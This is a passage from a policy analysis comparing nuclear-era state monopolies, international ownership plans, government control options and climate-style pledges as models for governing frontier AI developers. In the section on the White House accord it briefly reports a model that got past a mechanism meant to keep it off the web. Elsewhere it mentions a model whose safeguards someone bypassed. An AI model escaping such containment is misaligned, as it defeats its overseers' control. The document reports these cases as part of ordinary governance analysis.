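The history supports only part of this argument. Public ownership made the treaties easier to carry out, but it gave governments no reason to want them. By the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads, all owned by states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reviewed arms control treaties back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When the major powers gave up biological weapons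 in 1972, for example, they already had nuclear weapons, which served the purpose better. The Soviet Union then broke that treaty on a large scale in state-owned laboratories.

### Public ownership and private contractors in the United States

Private companies built and ran some of the plants under the American nuclear monopoly. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran K-25, a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee that had cost $512 million. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), DuPont agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt. The company had a reputation as a war profiteer from the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and let the government keep the patents. A few years later, according to Time's *How to Make a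 Buck*, DuPont took the same fee to build the plant for the hydrogen bomb, and the government paid all its costs.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the monopoly into law. It created an Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President appointed with the Senate's consent, and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners lost title and received compensation. Only the Commission could own plants that produced such material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Act also barred Americans from producing the material abroad.

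Congress let the Commission hire companies to run its plants. A contractor had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting. The President decided at least once a year how much material the plants would produce. General Electric ran Hanford on these terms from September 1946, and Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported an extension of the company's contract to 1956. The University of California managed the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

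The companies therefore supplied managers, engineers and much of the know-how, but they did not own the material or the plants and had no say in how many bombs the country made. Under a similar law for AI, a developer's staff could keep their jobs, but the government would own the model weights and the large training clusters, and would decide which models to train and who could use them.

Congress also limited the monopoly. Prospectors could own uranium ore in the ground but needed a licence to sell it once mined. The Commission had to support private research and supply it with material in amounts too small for a weapon. An AI law would need a similar limit, and a compute threshold is the obvious candidate.

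The civil part of the monopoly did not last. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under a government licence, and the first full-scale, privately financed American plant opened at Dresden, Illinois, in 1960. The government owned the fuel in such reactors until Congress gave up title to it in 1964, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. In 1998 the government also sold its uranium enrichment company to investors. Nuclear weapons stayed in government hands throughout. Congress could separate civil nuclear power from weapons because a power reactor is not a bomb, but the same AI model may write software for one customer and find weaknesses in a power grid for another.

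### The 1946 plan for an international owner

A national monopoly does not restrain other nations, and in 1946 the American government proposed to give its monopoly to an international body. The plan came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Three of the five members of the board that wrote it were executives, from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell telephone company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the board's physicist.

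They first considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry under international inspection, and unanimously rejected the idea. The steps towards a reactor and a bomb are largely the same, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and would inevitably see industrial secrets. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they inspected. Above all, rival governments with dangerous plants would suspect each other whatever the inspectors found.

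Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, or lease the deposits. It would also run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nobody else could lawfully do these things, so any unauthorised mine or enrichment plant would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out anyone's intentions.

Private companies kept a large role in the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves research reactors, medical isotopes and eventually power stations to nations and their citizens, who would use leased fuel that the report describes as hard to turn into a weapon. The Authority, as the fuel's international owner, would probably have leased it through governments, so companies would have dealt with the Authority only through their own states.

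Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept international ownership but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch also suggested that the UN could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, an idea that might have extended to company managers. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

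Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council left the vote without effect.

Later evidence suggests that the plan would have failed even without Baruch's demand about the veto, which he added to a design that had deliberately left enforcement out. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the Americans saw the bomb as their answer to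 Soviet troops in Europe and considered no concessions on the main design. One lesson Hatz draws from the literature is that a rival will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in another country's lead.

The failure had nothing to do with private ownership, because the American government already owned the bombs and the material. It could not agree with the Soviet Union on terms for handing them over. A similar proposal for AI would require a transfer from companies to governments and then one from governments to an international body, which is the step where the nuclear proposal failed.

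### One project for frontier AI

Proposals to model AI development on the Manhattan Project or CERN do not necessarily call for a state monopoly. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. It wanted the government to fund leading AI and cloud companies through long contracts, but did not ask Congress to take their models or forbid them to train others. Calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, are similarly ambiguous. CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, and an AI laboratory modelled on it could work alongside private developers.

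In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Member states would run the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and would enforce a moratorium on its development by anyone else. Companies could still make narrower systems. The proposal leaves aside how to get governments to agree.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give the fullest comparison between such a body, which they call an International Monopoly, and the alternatives. The easiest to set up is a non-proliferation regime, in which a few powers keep the technology and deny it to others. The leading states like it because it protects their position, and they can begin with export controls, which need nobody else's consent. It leaves fewer competitors but does not stop them from racing. It would be enough only if the rewards for taking risks fell as AI improved, much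 as an extra warhead was worth little to a country that could already retaliate.

Verified limits would restrain the leaders too, but states and companies would keep their own large clusters. Inspectors would have to find out what each cluster was doing and catch a forbidden training run early enough for other states to stop it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, for two reasons. The first, which was also the reasoning in 1946, is that if only one body may hold enough computing power to train a frontier model, inspectors can track the chips and need not examine what each country does with them. The second is that the monopoly might get so far ahead that nobody would bother to compete, especially if bigger projects have a growing advantage over smaller ones. They add that limits on development could instead keep rivals close together, which would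 make cheating more tempting.

The first reason is good, but it fits chips less well than plutonium. In 1946 hardly anyone outside the weapons programme needed plutonium. AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, so an international owner would have to take over much of the ordinary AI business or let others keep large clusters, and inspectors would again have to check what those clusters were doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given model. If quite modest AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a monopoly at the frontier would not remove the need for some form of worldwide verification.

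They conclude that it is too early to say which of the regimes is most feasible.

### From a contract to a seizure

A government can gain considerable control over a frontier developer without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which followed the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, treats seizure as the most extreme of several options. It expects Washington to demand information first, then attach conditions to training and release, then bring the developers into classified work. The government would take over a company only if these steps failed or a crisis intervened.

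The mildest form of control is a contract, under which the government buys access to a model and the company can refuse terms it dislikes. A golden share goes further by letting the government veto certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is an ordinary minority holding, which brings in money but gives it little control over the business. In June 2026, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI developers. Their effect would depend on the kind of share the government took.

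Compelled production means the government orders a private company to do certain work. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Biden administration's reporting order for AI developers, since revoked, relied on the same act. Nobody has settled how far the government could use the act to force a developer to train a model it did not want to make.

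Seizure would probably need a new law. When President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made the government give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

Applied to the example company, the four degrees of control look like this:

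| Degree of control | What the US government could do | What it still could not do | When the company's acts would count as the state's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Use the unreleased model on secure government servers | Stop the company from releasing the model to others, unless the contract allows it | When the company acts on government instructions |
| Golden share | Veto a release, or the transfer of weights to the Gulf site | Order the company to train a model | Rarely, since a veto is not direction |
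| Compelled production | Put government work first on the Texas cluster | Give orders to the owner of the Gulf servers | When the company does what the government has ordered |
| Seizure | Run the company and decide on every release | Enter the Gulf site without the host state's permission | When a government body runs the company or directs the act; ownership alone is not enough |

Even seizing the company, the strongest measure, might not secure the Gulf copy. The new managers Washington installed could order staff there to delete the weights, but the Gulf state could step in first and keep them. A golden share would be more useful if the government held it before the company sent the weights abroad. The government could then allow the transfer only if the Gulf state agreed to security rules and American inspections. For a treaty, this limited power over the timing of the transfer might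 be more useful than owning the company.

By mid-2026 the United States had partly entered the first two stages. An executive order in June set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before release, but it rejected licensing. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way round its safeguards. The Cairo Review argues that the episode showed it was not settled who had authority over such decisions, and that governments will probably respond by taking more power. It says formal nationalisation is not close.

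China has less need to seize its developers, because the party and the state already have many ways to direct them. Officials can withhold approval of a model, allocate computing power, steer purchases by state-owned companies or give informal instructions. State-backed funds have bought stakes of about one per cent in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which work much like golden shares. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will tighten licensing and demand access before it expropriates any company, even in a crisis over Taiwan. It calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it has lasted because officials want private companies to stay inventive.

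### Concentrated power, lost staff and a faster race

The most serious objection to a state monopoly is that it would give the strongest AI to the government, which already controls the police and the army. A government cannot use nuclear weapons to run a country, but it could use AI to watch its citizens or to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Private developers are a weak check on this, though they can turn down a contract. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar danger in an international monopoly, which a group of states could capture and use to exclude other countries. They expect poorer countries to be especially wary of such a monopoly.

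Defenders can answer that institutions may divide the power. Congress gave the bomb programme to a civilian commission in 1946, although the President settled its disagreements with the military. For an international body, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical locks that would stop a training run from starting unless several governments supplied their keys. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could attack them if the body broke the rules. These measures might reassure governments about each other, but they would do little to protect citizens from their own government if it held one of the keys. A national monopoly would have no foreign key-holders.

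Nationalisation could also drive away the people and money that make the developers useful. The Cairo Review warns that a state-run Chinese laboratory might lose its best researchers and become slower, even with privileged access to computing power. The nuclear contractors are a partly reassuring precedent, since General Electric and the University of California kept staff in government plants for years. But DuPont joined a wartime project at the President's request and could return to making nylon and other chemicals afterwards. A frontier developer would be giving up its main business, and many of its employees could find work abroad. Those who want to slow AI down may not mind a slower public project, provided that other countries slow down too.

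If the US government took over the country's AI developers, China would probably see a weapons programme and speed up its own. The Cairo Review finds that each side already interprets the other's closer ties with AI companies this way. Secrecy would not protect an American project for long. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that, even with security as tight as Los Alamos had, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did to Soviet spies in the 1940s, leaving rival teams close behind.

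Two public projects would be easier to bring into an agreement than a dozen companies, because each government could order its own project to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. But those two governments reached that agreement only after decades of building weapons. If AI is developing much faster than missiles did, and a state monopoly sets off a race in its first few years, the race could do its damage before the monopoly makes a treaty easier.

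### Companies that already have shareholders

In 1946 Congress nationalised an industry that barely existed outside the government. Public money had paid for Hanford and K-25, so there were few private owners to compensate. Private investors funded frontier AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars, and its shareholders include ordinary savers and pension funds. Taking over such companies would also make the government responsible for services that people and businesses use every day.

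The companies' size alone does not make nationalisation impossible. Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways in the late 1940s and paid the owners in government bonds. A government could also take only the frontier weights and training clusters, leaving the companies their search engines and cloud services. It would cost even less to forbid frontier training outside a public project, because American courts are less likely to require compensation for a ban than for a seizure. The developers would surely sue, and would lobby Congress while the case lasted.

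None of these measures would apply to China's open-weight models, and foreign customers who fear losing access to American systems have a reason to switch to Chinese ones. The Cairo Review predicts that tighter control by Washington will encourage this switch. An American monopoly would then cover a shrinking share of the world's AI, unless Beijing also stopped its companies from publishing their models' weights.

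## Company pledges and national law: the climate model

The climate regime leaves polluting companies in private hands and does not require international inspections of their plants. National law binds the companies, which can also make public promises that the UN records but cannot enforce. Frontier AI developers have signed several similar voluntary promises since 2023, but most governments have yet to pass comparable laws for frontier AI.

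### From a national pledge to a power company's allowances

Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each state party must draw up a "nationally determined contribution", a plan for its own emissions, and submit a new one every five years. The state chooses its own target and must take domestic measures aimed at meeting it. It must also report on its progress, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. The committee that oversees compliance must work in a "non-punitive" way.

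The European Union and its member states submit a joint plan, which promises to bring net emissions in 2030 to at least 55 per cent below their 1990 level. The EU's main tool for power stations and heavy industry is its emissions trading system, which started in 2005. For RWE, a German power company that burns brown coal, it works like this:

- The EU caps the total emissions of the sectors in the system and lowers the cap each year, to 62 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030.
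- RWE needs a permit for each power station, and must measure emissions by a method that the German authorities have approved.
- RWE buys allowances at auction or from other companies. Each one covers a tonne of carbon dioxide. Many factories still receive some free, but German power companies have had to pay for nearly all of theirs since 2013.
- After the year ends, an accredited private verifier checks the figures, and RWE has until 30 September to hand in enough allowances to match them.

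Suppose an RWE power station emits ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year when allowances cost €75 a tonne. RWE needs allowances worth €750 million. If it hands in a million too few, it must pay a fine of at least €100 for each missing tonne, which comes to at least €100 million, and still supply the missing allowances. The German authorities can collect the fine without citing the Paris Agreement, which places no duty on RWE.

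By 2024 the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005. The allowance price caused only part of this fall, since governments also subsidised wind and solar power. But the system shows that a government can, if it chooses, turn a loosely worded treaty into a precise charge on a private company.

The Paris Agreement does not require any state to set up such a system. A coal-burning power company in Texas pays no federal carbon price, and the United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

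### Non-party stakeholders and authorised carbon credits

Non-party stakeholders are companies, cities and other bodies that take part in the climate regime without being bound by the treaty. In a decision accompanying the 2015 Paris Agreement, states welcomed these bodies' efforts and invited them to register their pledges on a UN website, now called the Global Climate Action Portal. A company that registers gets publicity and perhaps better terms from investors. It can send people to the annual climate conferences but cannot vote there.

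RWE has promised to be climate neutral by 2040. Missing that target would not itself require the company to surrender any emissions allowances. National law can still give a voluntary promise some force, because advertising the promise may mislead customers. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that the airline KLM had misled consumers with claims about sustainable flying.

Companies have a more formal role in carbon-credit markets. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets private entities take part in a UN crediting mechanism if a state party authorises them. If a company wants to capture methane from a landfill in Ghana, for example, Ghana has to approve the project and authorise the company. A private, UN-accredited auditor checks the plan and later the results, and a UN supervisory body issues a credit for each tonne of emissions avoided. The company can then sell the credits abroad. If Ghana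 has authorised their use towards another country's target, it has to add those tonnes back to its own accounts so that the two countries do not both claim the same cut.

This gives a private company a legal place in a treaty mechanism, but only with a government's permission. The seller, the buyer and the auditor, whom the seller pays, may also all gain if emission cuts are overstated. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined the mechanism's predecessor and judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to have produced real extra cuts of the size claimed.

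### Few producers, many emitters

Climate regulators have to deal with emissions from millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes, but far fewer companies extract the fuel. The Carbon Majors database, run by the think tank InfluenceMap, traces emissions to these companies. Its January 2026 update linked half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 the year before.

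Most of the emissions in a producer's total come from customers burning the fuel it sold. Governments count emissions by where the fuel is burned. If a driver in Germany burns petrol made from Saudi oil, the carbon dioxide appears in both Germany's national inventory and Saudi Aramco's Carbon Majors total. Adding company and national totals would therefore count the same emissions twice. If the 32 companies closed, the world's emissions would not necessarily halve, because other producers would take over some of their sales.

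The same choice arises with AI. If a customer in Brazil uses an American model to commit fraud, a regulator could count the harm under Brazil or under the developer. Counting by developer is attractive because a developer can change a model for all its customers at once, which an oil company cannot do with petrol.

Carbon Majors is a weaker reason than it seems to treat private companies as the main actors, because states controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters in its 2026 update. Dealing with those companies largely means dealing with their governments, which is not the case for the leading AI developers.

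### What courts have said about states, Shell and RWE

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges unanimously found that states' duties go beyond their own emissions. A state may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence if it does not pass the laws needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction.

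The court also narrowed the freedom that the Paris Agreement gives governments to set their own targets, because each state's plan must reflect its highest possible ambition. A state outside the climate treaties still has a duty under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, to prevent significant harm to the climate.

Advisory opinions are not binding, though national courts and negotiators take them seriously. This one rests on decades of scientific agreement about greenhouse gases, which helped the court set a strict standard of diligence. There is no such agreement about which AI models are dangerous or how much testing is enough. A court asked about AI could apply the same legal principle, but would find it harder to say what a careful government should have done.

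Some campaigners have sued companies directly. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell, and in 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from their 2019 level by 2030. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's products, though Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions, but found no scientific basis for applying a particular percentage to one company. They also doubted that an order about customers' emissions would work, because if Shell stopped reselling fuel, its competitors could sell it instead. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

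Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house stands below a lake enlarged by melting glaciers, sued RWE for about €17,000 towards flood defences. The sum was 0.47 per cent of the cost, which matched RWE's share of historical industrial emissions according to Carbon Majors research. After nearly ten years, a German appeal court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the risk of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about one per cent. But the court accepted that a large emitter could, in principle, be liable for its share of damage on the other side of the world.

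Both claimants persuaded an appeal court that a company can have legal duties over climate harm, but neither won a remedy there. Some of their difficulties would disappear in an AI case. If one developer's model caused an accident, the court would not need to work out the developer's share of a global total. But the claimant might have to get confidential records from the developer and show that it was still responsible despite a thief's or customer's decision.

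### The case for dealing with AI companies directly

The UN climate convention dates from 1992, but the first treaty with binding emission targets, the Kyoto Protocol, did not enter into force until 2005. A company can act much faster. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. No treaty or statute required it to do so. If dangerous models may arrive before diplomats can finish a treaty, governments have good reason to get promises from developers in the meantime.

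Governments also need the developers' knowledge of their models. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, argues that no leader of the Group of Seven, the club of large industrial democracies, is an expert on AI, and that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model shocked them all by exposing security weaknesses in their own systems. Diplomats who negotiated without the developers could easily set limits in the wrong place.

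An agreement among a dozen AI developers could cover most of the world's frontier training, provided the Chinese developers joined. By comparison, the EU has to supervise roughly 10,000 power stations and factories in its emissions trading system.

In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argue that companies should have seats beside states in negotiations over AI. They say technology companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty over AI, since they decide what their systems can do and who may use them, so rules that governments make alone would fail. They accept that companies lack the legitimacy of an elected government, but think AI cannot be governed effectively without them.

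They propose three institutions: a scientific panel like the one for climate, a body to manage the rivalry between the United States and China, and a board, modelled on the one that monitors global finance, to respond when AI threatens to disrupt world politics. Suleyman was running an AI developer, Inflection, when the essay appeared, so he stood to gain a seat under the plan.

Their argument supports involving companies early more strongly than it supports treating them as the equals of states. Governments can also require developers by law to share what they know, as Germany does with RWE's emissions data, and having only a few companies to deal with helps legislators as much as diplomats. Legislation cannot easily match the speed at which a company can act. But a company that stops a model overnight can restart it just as quickly, so a pledge is most useful while a law is being prepared.

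### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledges

The Biden administration obtained the first prominent set of AI pledges in July 2023, from seven companies. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies' pledges included testing their models before release and protecting unreleased weights from theft.

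In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies went further by signing a pledge to foster AI safety. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among them. Anthropic and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates also signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

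The commitments work much like the Paris Agreement. Companies follow a common procedure but set their own thresholds, just as states set their own targets. A developer can raise its threshold without breaking its promise to stop, even though that promise sounds absolute. The commitments encourage companies to take advice from outsiders, including their home governments, but do not require anyone's approval.

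Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed domestic AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance led by a research academy under China's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by having people attack them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research into the risks of frontier AI.

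The Chinese text has no counterpart to the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high, but Chinese companies already need official clearance before they offer many AI services to the public. Officials have concentrated on political content and other harms from the output, but they can refuse clearance. In that respect, China has more of the legal half of the climate model than the United States does.

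### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

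Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
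2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, and every report goes to the company's own board. The accord creates no new legal requirement and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether legislators should later make the steps law. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that such guardrails sometimes fail. A model had recently got past the mechanism OpenAI used to keep it off the web.

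The accord originally had no timetable, but in early December the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

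The deadlines make the pledges easier to check, because an outsider can at least ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They don't ensure that companies keep the pledges. Congress could also make the pledges compulsory. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by early December Congress had before it three serious bills, each of which would create a regulator able to block dangerous models.

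### AI chiefs at the Evian summit

Three months before the accord, AI executives had lunch with the G7 leaders at Evian, in the French Alps. Kirton notes that the session, on 17 June, was only the second formal one that G7 leaders had held with business leaders during a summit. The first was with internet executives in 2011. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump, and Amodei sat next to the host, President Macron of France.

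Besides the three leading American developers, the guests included the heads of Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees the wider guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on American technology.

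They had new cause for concern because the US had barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models as of 12 June, and the company had responded by suspending everyone's access.

The executives asked for new institutions. Altman called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially, according to Axios' *New global order*. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models, Axios reported in *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Linking access to standards would give other governments a practical reason to adopt them, but it would also let the United States decide who had met them.

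The leaders agreed to share data and work on impartial evaluations and common methods of assessment, but they did not create such a body. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found no binding outcomes. The executives spoke and were photographed like heads of government, but only the leaders issued the joint statement.

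### The example company

Suppose the example company signs commitments like those from Seoul and the White House. Suppose also that the United States, the Gulf state and the EU each submit a national plan for AI safety, as parties do under the Paris Agreement, and pass whatever laws they think the plan needs.

| Part of the business | What the company's pledges would do | What national law would need to add |
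|---|---|---|
| Next frontier run in Texas | The company tests the model during training and stops if the risk passes its own threshold | A threshold that the company cannot change by itself, with a penalty for crossing it |
| Rented site in the Gulf | It applies the same tests and security as in Texas | Duties for the owner of the servers, who may have signed nothing |
| Unreleased model | Its auditor and board review the controls | Reports to a government, and a power to act on them |
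| Sales in the EU | They add little to what EU law requires | The EU's AI Act already makes the company assess serious risks, and a code of practice offers a way to comply |

The Gulf site shows the main advantage of a pledge. The company can apply its own rules on the same day to every site it uses, in any country. Pledges can also fill the gap in coverage of the unreleased model, because both the Seoul commitments and the accord extend to models in development.

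A legislature can build on a pledge, as California did in 2025. Its law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Much of this repeats what companies promised in Seoul, but a company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, and far less than RWE would pay if it were a million allowances short.

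In the hypothetical attack on hospitals, the company's broken security pledge would be useful evidence in a lawsuit by the injured country, especially if the company had advertised its security to customers. The country could also use the reasoning of the 2025 advisory opinion to argue that the two governments had failed to regulate. If the United States had promised very little in its national plan, the injured country would have no treaty target to cite, and the dispute would again depend on the general duty of due diligence.

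The climate model also assumes that harm adds up slowly. When one company misses its target, a little more carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere, and deeper cuts elsewhere can make up for it. This is why RWE can buy an allowance from another company and keep its power station running. But an AI developer cannot make a dangerous release safe by paying a competitor to be more careful. If nine out of ten companies kept their pledges, that would be an excellent result in climate policy but might be a poor one for catastrophic risks.

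The main risk to a voluntary scheme therefore comes from the companies that stay out. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No Chinese developer signed it either. A US law could cover American companies whether or not they had signed, but only China could pass such a law for Chinese companies.

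### Who gave the companies a seat?

Critics object that companies should not help to write the rules that will govern them. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, who owes legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, described the executives at Evian as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders. A country without a frontier developer could have less influence over AI rules than Anthropic or OpenAI.

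The usual reply is that governments remain in charge of the process. France chose the guests for the lunch at Evian, and the G7 leaders decided what to promise afterwards. Five days earlier, the US government had shown that it could take a company's best models off the market with one order. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and said that American law would govern OpenAI.

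The reply is largely right about Evian. The executives lobbied but did not vote or sign. What happens next depends on the governments, whose compliance with earlier G7 commitments on AI and quantum technology Kirton puts at 74 per cent.

This argument is less convincing for the White House accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg, and Stan reports that he circulated the draft before the lunch. Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The government did decide, since the president could have refused to sign or insisted on penalties. But a regulated company started the text and had good reason to leave out a fine, as RWE would if it drafted the emissions cap.

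Secrecy makes this worse. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House discussed its framework for reviewing frontier models with selected companies and had no plans to publish it. Smaller developers were unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), and they have clear reason to be if their larger competitors know the rules and they do not. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release the framework. Voters can hardly hold their government to account for what it agreed with companies if they cannot read it.

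The climate regime is more open to outside organisations. Under the 1992 convention, a qualified organisation can attend as an observer unless at least a third of the states present object. Environmental groups and small businesses can attend on the same terms as oil companies. Equal access does not produce equal influence, and campaigners counted more than 1,600 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2025 conference in Brazil. But the lobbyists' opponents also attended and could read the draft texts.

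AI meetings can also consult groups other than governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a 2026 meeting that followed six months of consultation and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' capacity first, while most of the others ranked safety first. A host that invited only heads of government and chief executives would not have learned of this difference.

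Even an open meeting of states can leave out the people most affected, and a closed one can also exclude whole countries. At Evian, the G7 included companies from all its members but did not include China. Bitter concludes that the summit left open whether it could claim universal legitimacy. The reply that "states decide" is true only of the states that took part. Kenya and Brazil were partner countries at the summit, according to the G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026), but most developing countries did not help decide which companies would be heard or what they would be asked to do.

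## Private assessors and codes under government authority

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own external auditor, who reports to the company's board. A government could keep private auditors but make them answer to it instead. It would authorise these licensed assessors to test or certify AI developers, and could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. The main attraction is the assessors' expertise, because few civil servants can judge a frontier model and developers can usually outbid the government for the people who can.

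### Regulatory markets

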